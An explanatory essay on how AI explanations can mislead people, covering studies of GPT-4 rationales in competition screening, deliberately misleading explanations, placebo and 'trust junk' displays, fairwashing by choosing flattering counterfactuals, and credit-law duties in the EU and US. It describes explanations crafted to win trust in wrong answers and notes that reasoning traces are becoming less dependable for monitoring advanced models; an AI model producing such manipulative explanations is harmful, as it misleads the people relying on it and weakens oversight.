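In some decisions, the reader has nothing to check an argument against. Lane and colleagues studied one such decision with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. Their 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, decided which of 48 entries to a global health competition should advance. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

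In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without. When GPT-4 based a rejection on objective criteria, which evaluators could check in the application, the rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, so rationales seem to have mattered most where evaluators could not check them. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

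Evaluators who used their mouse more after GPT-4 recommended a rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. This could mean that reading closely makes people sceptical, or that people who already disagree look for support.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from an experiment in which evaluators worked alone, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and a rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendations, especially recommendations to reject an entry. They agreed more often when the rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across criteria. Both groups with AI made better decisions than evaluators working alone, but adding the rationale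 did not improve decisions further.

According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers now find in a 2026 version that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales also led evaluators to accept more of the AI's wrong rejections, turning down entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers believe that evaluators relied on the rationales instead of checking, and so made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

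The two versions differ on whether evaluators with rationales did better than evaluators with no AI, which suggests that this result depends on the analysis. Neither version finds that rationales improved decisions more than a recommendation alone, and both find that rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, mainly when it recommended rejection.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the 2026 version by the consultancy Okoone, adds that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75 per cent of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54 per cent without AI. If so, the rationales hardly changed how often people agreed with GPT-4 overall, but they did change which recommendations people followed. According to Okoone, evaluators with rationales also let through fewer weak entries. An organisation that screens payments for fraud might welcome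 that trade, but a competition looking for unusual ideas would lose more from it, because a rejected entry gets no second look.

The researchers attribute the pull towards rejection partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting an idea also keeps things as they are and commits no money, and the evaluator now has a ready-made argument for doing so. But "wrong" here means contrary to the judgement of four experts, and nobody knows yet which of the 48 ideas would have worked.

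GPT-4's rationales persuaded people even though no one had set out to mislead them. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations deliberately written to make people trust a wrong answer, which Ehsan and Riedl would call a dark pattern. The more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with these explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones, and most based their trust on the explanation rather than the facts. Misleading explanations worked better in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Participants who repeatedly caught them gradually trusted the AI less. The study mainly measured trust, not over-reliance.

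### What helped, and where it failed

In the exam experiment, participants accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47 per cent, when they read arguments for and against the answer. The effect of these arguments depended on what the reader knew. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, those who read both sides judged 64 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 47 per cent for those who saw only the answer. On problems they said they could not solve, the two-sided text did about as well as the trace. On problems they said they already knew how to answer, it did worst, at 62 per cent compared with 80 for the answer alone. These subgroups come from an already small sample, so the pattern may not hold in a larger one. It could arise because a language model can write a convincing case against a right answer as easily as one for a wrong answer.

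Opposing arguments also seem less useful when the AI is usually right. Suppose it is right 80 times in 100 and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Readers of both arguments would then misjudge about 35 answers, compared with 32 for readers of the one-sided justification and 30 for readers of the trace. Readers of both arguments would catch one or two more wrong answers than the other groups, but they would also reject several more right ones. People would probably accept more answers from a better AI, which would lower all three figures.

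Other researchers have recommended similar designs but have not shown that they work. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using language models as devil's advocates that challenge an AI's explanations. It also criticizes studies of AI-written narratives for rarely testing convincingly whether the narratives help people catch more errors. Lane and colleagues suggest, according to Okoone, giving evaluators reasons both to accept and to reject an idea, but their experiment did not test this.

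There is better evidence for giving people sources. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations, sources and inconsistencies in an experiment with general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues add that people given sources were more confident in their own answers but clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

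It is unclear why the sources helped. Kim and colleagues had picked links to accurate, high-quality pages, and Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources helped more by looking credible than through their contents. If they are right, the benefit may not carry over to a chatbot that attaches a respectable link to a claim the page doesn't support, since most users would never open it. Many more people read the documents when they were on the same screen. In the fact-checking experiment, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim.

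Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies. Similarly, one of the fact-checkers wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic", and others became suspicious when an explanation didn't match the documents.

This safeguard works only if the explanation contains a contradiction and the reader spots it. A wrong answer can come with a consistent argument, and consistency was one of the qualities that made Lane's evaluators follow GPT-4. As models write more coherently, readers will probably find fewer contradictions, even if some answers are still wrong.

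Designers can try to bring out the conflicts, as Warren and colleagues did in their explanations of uncertainty. Participants who read these explanations used 32 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts, not significantly fewer than the 36 per cent used by those with no explanation. They also used slightly fewer of the right ones. Some found the texts hard to follow, and one called the AI "very contradictory and confused", despite having found it very helpful on other claims.

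## How explanations make people approve systems they have not understood

Suppose a bank's head of lending is deciding whether to buy a system that scores loan applications. The vendor shows her a dozen applications, each with a risk score and a bar chart explaining it. The charts make sense to her, so she feels that she knows how the model works and signs the contract. All twelve scores may have been right, but she has approved thousands of future scores based on an understanding that nobody has tested.

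### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they know how things work in more detail than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

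One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of something assume they know how the parts work together. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) suspected in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that feature attributions encourage this mistake. A SHAP chart lists the factors in a loan decision and gives each a number, but it does not show how the model combines them.

To test this, the researchers asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. Based on SHAP values, entries that raised the estimate were coloured red and those that lowered it blue. Participants could also call up new requests or invent an applicant and see the prediction. They rated their understanding of the model several times, on a scale where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7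 meant also knowing how the features interact.

One group of 107 people took part online, unsupervised. Another 40, mostly students, took part with a researcher present on a video call.

| Average self-rating, 1 to 7 | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
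| After trying to predict its answers | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on the eight-question test. The online group averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85, so people who had placed themselves above the middle of the scale did, on average, less than one question better than chance.

After writing down how the model worked, 48 per cent of the supervised group lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but only 25 per cent of the online group did, and the online group's average drop was not significant. The supervised group had spent about ten minutes exploring the explanations and the online group about four, so Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort. Taking the test did not significantly lower either group's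 ratings, and most people found out how little they understood only when they saw their results.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the test scores. They may have risen after the explanations because people had spent more time with the table, since no group studied the predictions for longer without explanations. The last drop came after people saw a poor result, which would lower anyone's confidence. Such drops may not be specific to the subject being explained. Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that after people tried to explain how a zipper works, they also said they knew less about how snow forms. The study that collected the ratings also didn't test anyone who had seen no explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved real understanding a little or not at all.

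### From a few cases to the whole model

Each row of Chromik's table was a local explanation, an account of one prediction. The head of lending in the demonstration also saw only local explanations, and she used them to judge the whole model.

This can go wrong even when every chart is faithful to the model. Suppose that low income and short job tenure are each uncommon among applicants, and that the bank's model adds 14 points of risk only when someone has both. SHAP splits a joint effect like this about evenly, so the chart for a refused applicant with both shows about seven points for tenure. Short tenure adds nothing for an applicant with a good income, but the head of lending would probably conclude from the chart that it adds seven points for everyone. She would then approve the model believing it follows a rule that it doesn't, and without knowing about the joint effect.

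Chromik and colleagues saw this kind of mistake when six of the supervised participants thought aloud. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some based a rule on partial information, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Participants also found it hard to tell when an unusual case reflected a general pattern.

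Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of the score given to Alex, an applicant for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves that showed how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. All nine assumed that the trends applied to other applicants. They also all used the shape or size of a curve to judge how important that feature had been to Alex's current score, which the curves do not show.

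Offering more kinds of explanation may not prevent such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues put Alex's curves on a dashboard beside a feature attribution and a counterfactual, which together contained everything needed to answer the researchers' questions. Most interviewees kept to the explanation they found easiest, used the others to confirm what they already thought, and set aside any that didn't fit. A chatbot that supplied further explanations on request didn't reliably correct them either, because it never told them why their first inference was wrong.

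The researchers then built an assistant that first tells the user why the explanation on the screen can't answer their question, then shows one that can. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. The interviews involved too few people to show how common the original mistake is, but they show how it happens. People who needed a fact missing from an explanation rarely noticed that it was missing, and made an assumption instead.

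### Accurate information about a discriminatory model

The explanations in those studies were at least about how the model treated an applicant. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested information that was accurate but nearly useless for judging the model. Their model predicted that every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, and that all other graduates would pass.

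The model was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but 94.8 per cent of the candidates had passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate. The gap between the two figures also means that most of the Black men it predicted would fail had passed.

The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to see one of three versions of the same predictions:

- The basic version, seen by 28 people, gave the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note about the model's origin at a prestigious university.
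- The second version, seen by 27 people, added statistics about its accuracy.
- The full version, seen by 28 people, also added charts of how the candidate's scores compared with others' and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The full version displayed every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender.

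Each person judged whether eight candidates would pass. Those who saw the full version agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanations. Trust scores were 16.8 with the basic version, 20.1 with the second and 25.3 with the full one, though only the difference between the basic and full versions was significant.

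Some people did notice the discrimination. In the basic group, 12 of 28 mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written answers, and the share was lower in the other two groups. The basic group also rated the model less fair across races (3.9 out of 7, against 4.8 in both other groups). Ratings of gender bias, of bias in general and of the model's ethics did not differ significantly. One participant praised the model for having "no racial or gender bias". Only three of the 83 people partly identified what the model based its predictions on, and nobody identified it fully.

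The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. The groups were small, and three of the four fairness ratings showed no reliable effect. The accuracy statistics alone did not change how often people agreed with the model, so the effect on agreement came from the charts and candidate profiles. The researchers measured agreement, trust, satisfaction and perceived fairness, but did not ask whether anyone should be allowed to use the model. The extra material contained no false statement, so checking each item for accuracy would have found nothing wrong, but people who saw all of it trusted a model that failed people for being Black men more than they otherwise would have.

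The result also depends on what the researchers chose to leave out. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a bar labelled "gender" helped people see that the model was unfair. A faithful attribution for the bar exam model would have shown only race and gender.

### Satisfied with an empty explanation

Buyers often judge a product by whether the people who try it like it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether satisfaction can distinguish a useful explanation from a placebo. In the study, 189 people in the United States chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. A third also read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read a placebo, for example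 that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation.

Everyone then did ten cases without help. Those who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The useful explanations were significantly better than the placebos, which were no better than no explanation. Yet the useful and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

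*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with chess puzzles that gave a similar result. A placebo explanation might read "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one named the tactic. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between people who got useful explanations, placebos or none. The placebo group did well while practising with the assistant, but its average score fell by 21 per cent once the assistant was gone. The average fell by 7 per cent for the group without explanations and rose by 2 per cent for the group with useful ones. These figures leave out many unfinished or careless attempts, and the placebo group had no such early advantage in the pension study.

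The researchers expected placebo explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but neither experiment found this. In these experiments, a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference between an explanation that taught people something and one that didn't. A bank that surveyed its staff after a trial could be misled in the same way.

Detailed explanations with real content are harder to judge, because people who feel that such explanations help them understand more may be right. In Anik and Bunt's study of 32 people, participants felt that they understood AI systems better when given detailed descriptions of the training data than when given summaries. To test whether their understanding was better, the researchers asked them to name each system's advantages and disadvantages and graded the answers for accuracy.

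Anik and Bunt concede that asking participants to list a system's strengths and weaknesses was a poor test of understanding. People can list plausible ones without understanding the system deeply, and participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same description, which made the answers hard to grade. Without a sound measure of understanding, the study can't show whether people's greater confidence was justified. It also can't show what that confidence would have led them to do, because participants made no decisions with real consequences.

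The way people read the detailed descriptions gives some reason for concern. They attended to some parts and overlooked others, which Anik and Bunt consider consistent with looking for support for a first impression. The summaries sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful, and doubt may be the right response for a buyer who has read only a summary.

### From one person's confidence to a missing check

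A loan officer who accepts a wrong refusal harms one applicant, but a head of lending who approves a faulty model harms everyone whose data triggers the fault. Her approval can also remove later checks, because the risk manager may assume that she has examined the model, and the auditor may assume that they both have. One person's illusion of understanding could therefore create false security across an institution, though the experiments cover only the beginning of that process.

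Nobody in these studies was a buyer, manager or auditor of AI systems, and Chromik and colleagues warn that risk managers may reason quite differently from lay people. Still, there are some hints that expertise and authority offer little protection. Chromik and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday ones. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 people in which power made people more overconfident in general but had little effect on the illusion of explanatory depth. People in charge therefore seem likely to be about as prone to the illusion as everyone else, but this is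 an inference.

It is also uncertain whether confidence in a system leads people to approve it. In the closest test, an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations made people less willing to recommend faulty dog-breed classifiers. So an explanation that reveals something of a system's fault can make people less likely to approve it, and the danger comes mainly from explanations that leave the fault out, as the padded displays of the bar exam model did.

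Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that people who believe they already understand a system stop looking at its explanations, but they do not test this in an experiment. Warren and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in their fact-checking study, where people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. Those people were checking single claims, though, not approving a system. No study here followed an organisation to see whether it dropped its checks after approving a system.

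If approval does remove later checks, the effect could be large. Suppose the head of lending, the risk manager and the auditor each have an independent 40 per cent chance of finding the fault in the bank's model. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If the other two rely on the head of lending's approval instead of checking, it is 60 per cent. It could be nearly as high if all three check but use only the vendor's dashboard, because a display that hides the fault from one of them will probably hide it from the others.

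## How organisations and laws can mistake an explanation for a check

The vendor's dashboard reaches the head of lending, the risk manager and the auditor partly because regulators and corporate buyers ask for AI systems that explain their decisions. Once they write this requirement into a law or a purchasing form, misplaced confidence in explanations can become routine.

Suppose a bank's purchasing form asks whether a lending system explains its decisions. The vendor adds SHAP charts, which cost it little because the software is free. A compliance officer sees a chart beside every score and ticks the box within a minute. Finding out whether the model refuses the wrong people would take much longer, because the bank would have to wait to see which borrowers default. Even then, it wouldn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. If staff prioritise the items on the form, the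 bank may put off the test. When a refused applicant complains, the complaints team can send her the chart and close the case.

Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, as in the pitfalls that Ehsan and Riedl describe. They advise organisations to avoid such pitfalls by training designers and users to ask what could go wrong, and by letting staff resist incentives that put adoption above everything else.

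### The box-ticking argument

In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI governance could turn into "box-ticking". They reasoned that laws call for transparent AI without defining an adequate explanation, and that existing methods cannot reliably produce one. Companies would still supply explanations to avoid legal trouble, and vendors would sell them products for the purpose. Officials would then think the problem was solved, companies would think their systems worked as intended, and the public would trust any AI that came with a legally required explanation, with each group's confidence strengthening the others'.

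The technical part of this argument is the best supported. Chung and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and gave it three copies of one picture of a 3, each with different random noise added. The network read all three correctly and with high confidence, but LIME marked quite different parts of the digit each time. They also trained a model that told benign from malignant lung tumours with 86 per cent accuracy. Its heatmaps highlighted the tumours, as a clinician would hope, but did not show which features of the tumours the model was using.

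These demonstrations show that the problems exist but don't measure how common they are. They also involve neural networks. A lender that simply adds up points for income, savings and so on can state exactly how many points an applicant lost and where, so at least in that case the lender can meet a duty to explain.

The evidence about the market is thinner. In April 2024 Chung and colleagues read the documentation of two products, one from the start-up Arthur and one from Google. Arthur advertised "explainability" for image models without describing its strengths and weaknesses, and disclosed only in a technical reference that the product ran LIME. Google published limitations, but Chung and colleagues thought them too narrow. They also write that most of the products they surveyed do not interact meaningfully with the underlying model, but they don't list the products or explain how they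 judged them. The claim does not fit LIME well, since LIME runs the model on altered inputs.

Chung and colleagues predict that people become less vigilant once explanations are available, and this is the part of their argument that matters most for false security. They cite studies in which explanations raised individual users' trust, and one in which LIME and SHAP made fraud analysts less accurate, but they name no organisation that cut its testing after it began to supply explanations. Experiments in which people approved systems they had not understood make the prediction more plausible but do not test it.

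### What European law asks for

Much of the law behind the argument has changed since 2024. Chung and colleagues thought the proposed AI Liability Directive could put the most pressure on companies in Europe. It would have let courts presume, in some lawsuits, that a fault in an AI system had caused the claimant's loss. For a high-risk system, the company could have avoided this presumption by showing that the claimant had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself, which would have given companies good reason to publish detailed explanations. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. That order had mentioned explainability once and did not bind companies that used AI.

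The EU's AI Act became law in June 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit. Chung and colleagues quoted Article 13 from the 2021 draft, which required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The final Article 13 keeps this standard and still doesn't say how much transparency is sufficient, so the complaint that the law is vague still holds.

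However, the final Act also requires much more than explanations. Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions that state how accurate the system was in testing, which known circumstances could make it risky and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and who stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. Other articles require risk management and monitoring after sale. A bank that met all these duties could not use a chart in place of a test.

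Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which was not in the 2021 draft, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. The organisation that made the decision must describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions a loan officer makes with the help of a score, as well as decisions a machine makes alone.

Enforcement could still allow box-ticking. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance and no outside body has to examine the model. A provider could therefore do the laborious parts badly while doing the visible parts well. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, because the EU has postponed the duties. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August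 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them purely by automated means. When Chung and colleagues wrote, lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the decision or only to a general description of the system. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled the question in February 2025.

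The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, CK, whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

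CK then asked Vienna's city council, the enforcing authority, to make the firm comply. The council refused because it considered the firm's duty met, although the firm had given her nothing more since the ruling. She went to court again, and the court found clear signs that the firm's information was factually wrong. It described her credit standing as very good, but the phone company had relied on an assessment that she could not afford ten euros a month.

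This is the closest thing to a documented case of an institution mistaking an explanation for a check. The council accepted an explanation that did not match the decision it was supposed to explain. But this is a single case, and the European court left it to the Austrian judges to establish whether there was a mismatch.

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because they cannot contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand. The company had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the information it gave differed from the real assessment, it had to explain the difference. It could not refuse everything by claiming trade secrecy. It had to give the allegedly secret material to the authority or court, which would decide how much CK could see.

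The judgment therefore removes some of the vagueness that Chung and colleagues complained about, but it does less to help people verify what they receive. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the firm to disclose the data it used, the formula, and the value it gave her for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information's accuracy. The CJEU did not require the list. It ruled that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation by itself, and suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. That is a counterfactual explanation, and a company can usually choose from many of them.

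### One refusal and two honest letters

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, American lenders must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Chung and colleagues praise this as a clear standard that rules out any model whose main factors nobody can isolate.

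According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose among several methods of picking the reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants.

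Suppose a lender awards points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 50. It gives few points for living in a neighbourhood where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, although people there repay as reliably as others with the same finances. A man from one of these neighbourhoods scores 44.

| Points | Applicant | Average of people just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
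|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Time in job | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Savings | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Neighbourhood | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 44 | 51 | 66 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 4 points for time in his job and 2 for income, so a letter with two reasons would list those. He lost no points for his neighbourhood here, because people who barely passed live in similar places. Compared with all applicants, he lost 9 points for his neighbourhood and 7 for income, so the letter would list his neighbourhood first.

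Both letters would describe real factors and follow a method in the commentary. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but whether his neighbourhood was one depends on whom the lender compares him with. A lender that would rather not mention neighbourhoods can choose a comparison that keeps them out of the letter.

Counterfactual explanations leave the lender a similar choice. The man is 6 points short, and the lender could truthfully tell him either that a higher income would have got him the loan or that he would have scored 53 and passed if he lived in an average neighbourhood.

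### Choosing the flattering explanation

Researchers call it fairwashing when explanations are used to make an unfair model look fair. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank tells a rejected applicant from another group that he would have got the loan with double the income, but not that he would have got it if he had belonged to the favoured group.

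Their paper shows how much choice a provider has over an explanation. They took one refused applicant from a set of Australian credit data and used a range of algorithms to generate counterfactuals for him. In one, he would have got the loan if he had had a bank account. Another changed only his other investments. A third changed all fourteen details about him, including his sex. The researchers conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms, and they cite tests on several datasets in which it was also possible to keep particular features out.

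Explanation algorithms such as SHAP and LIME rest on different assumptions, and a complex model generally has no single "true" reason for a decision that would show which algorithm is right. Providers can choose between algorithms, adjust an algorithm's settings, or pick from several explanations that the same algorithm produces. Each of these explanations may be technically accurate, so an inspector who checks one explanation letter against the model may find nothing wrong.

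Having several explanations to choose from can help developers debug their own model, and a loan applicant who receives several counterfactuals can pick one she can act on. The choice becomes a problem when the provider's interests conflict with the recipient's, as they do when an applicant suspects discrimination. Most developers reportedly choose among explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb such as personal preference, so a bank could end up by accident with a method that makes its model look good, if its staff prefer charts that look sensible.

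A company can also discriminate through its explanations when its model is fair. Goethals and colleagues imagine a company that gives applicants from a group it favours small, practical suggestions, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to change their age or earn far more. The model treats both groups alike, so a test of its decisions would find no discrimination, but only the favoured group learns how to succeed next time. The paper presents its examples as possible scenarios and does not estimate how often they occur.

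### When the test goes and the letter stays

Comparing results can reveal discrimination that the letters leave out. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income, time in job and savings, the lender in the example approves 40 per cent of those from minority neighbourhoods and 70 per cent of those from other neighbourhoods. An auditor could see that gap without reading any explanations.

US credit law has recently given lenders less reason to make this comparison. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", which let people challenge a lending practice for its discriminatory results even if the lender had not intended them. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reports that the agency removed the test in a rule of April 2026 because it believes the 1974 Act does not recognise this kind of liability. The page still lists the notice of refusal among the subjects the regulation covers.

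The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* describes a challenge by fair housing groups and others, who did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Written arguments will continue until January 2027. Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

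In May 2025 the CFPB also withdrew two circulars, one on giving reasons when a complex algorithm makes the decision and one on the proper use of its sample refusal forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The circulars interpreted the regulation, so the duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains.

The CFPB cited its reading of the Act as the reason for these changes. Regulators were not acting on a belief that explanations made testing unnecessary, and lenders can still test their results. But applicants now depend more on the refusal letter for protection from discrimination, and the man from the low-scoring neighbourhood could receive one that doesn't mention where he lives.

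### Why a stated reason is still worth having

People are well placed to catch errors about themselves, provided that the explanation names the detail that is wrong. The loan applicant whose employer changed its name can bring six years of payslips if the bank tells her that the problem is her time in the job. She knows at once that the bank has the wrong date, whereas the model's developers might take months to notice the faulty data feed. If the bank tells her only that she failed, she doesn't know which document to bring.

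A duty to give reasons can also expose a bad system. Under the US commentary, a lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender that would be embarrassed to print a factor in thousands of letters has a reason to remove it from the model. In the Vienna case, CK's best evidence was the contradiction between the firm's explanation and the refusal, which the judges could not have found if the firm had told her nothing.

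These are good reasons to keep requiring explanations, but the ability to contest a decision is a limited safeguard. The European judgment came more than five years after CK first won in court, and few people would fight that long over a phone contract. Someone given a reason that makes the decision look better than it was will contest the wrong thing. The man who is told he has not been in his job long enough may wait two years and apply again, and will not think to complain about the use of his neighbourhood. Each applicant also sees only their own letter, so a pattern that would be obvious across a thousand refusals can look like bad luck to each person refused.

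In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) defend explanations on similar terms. They propose systems in which people can question an explanation and give feedback, and in which disputed cases go to someone with the authority to deal with them. They hold that this would make harm easier to detect and decisions easier to contest, but would not reduce harm without records of what the system did and an institution that acts on complaints. The paper argues for this position but does not test it on real decisions. It also cites a warning by Alpsancar and colleagues that designers and institutions, rather than the people affected, often define what "users need" from an explanation. A complaints team may need a letter that closes the case, while the applicant needs one that would help her reopen it.

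### What has to come with an explanation

Explanations are safest when paired with a test that doesn't depend on them. Someone independent of the vendor should use the bank's records, not the vendor's dashboard, to compare the model's decisions with later outcomes and across groups. Goethals and colleagues want mandatory audits by outsiders with no stake in the result. Their scenario involves unequal advice, so the auditors should also examine the explanations, for example by checking whether each group receives suggestions its members can follow.

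Such audits cost money and have gaps. An auditor can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid unless the lender approves a few of them as an experiment or finds out how they fared with other lenders. An auditor who finds no problem should therefore state these gaps.

Providers should also state the limits of their explanations. Until governments agree on standard methods, Goethals and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to disclose which explanation method they use and with what settings. They admit that this would leave some room for manipulation, but a company that had declared its method could not quietly switch to another whenever a result looked bad. In the points system example, the lender would have to disclose whether it compares applicants with everyone or only with people who barely passed, and an auditor could then ask what the other comparison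 shows. For high-stakes decisions, they also recommend giving more attention to models simple enough to follow without a separate explainer.

Tests of an explanation method and statements of its limits go out of date. Chung and colleagues give the example of a medical model trained on patients in African hospitals and later used in Asia, where both its predictions and its explanations could become misleading. An explanation method that passed its tests in the first setting would need new tests in the second. Developers who oversee AI models by reading their reasoning traces have reason for similar caution, since the UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring the most advanced models.

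A buyer could build much of this into the purchasing form. The bank could ask who outside the company last tested the system, on which applicants, and how often it was wrong for each group, instead of asking whether it explains its decisions. The bank could also ask which faults the explanations are known to miss. Once the system is running, the bank could count how many refused applicants appeal and how many of them turn out to be right. If it overturned many refusals for short job tenure, it would have grounds to look for a fault in its data, even though each refusal had come with a sensible reason.

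## How to measure the three harms in user studies

A bank can look for faults in an AI system before it signs the contract by running a user study, in which its own loan officers try the system and its explanations on past applications. If it waits for appeals instead, it learns about a fault from applicants it has already refused.

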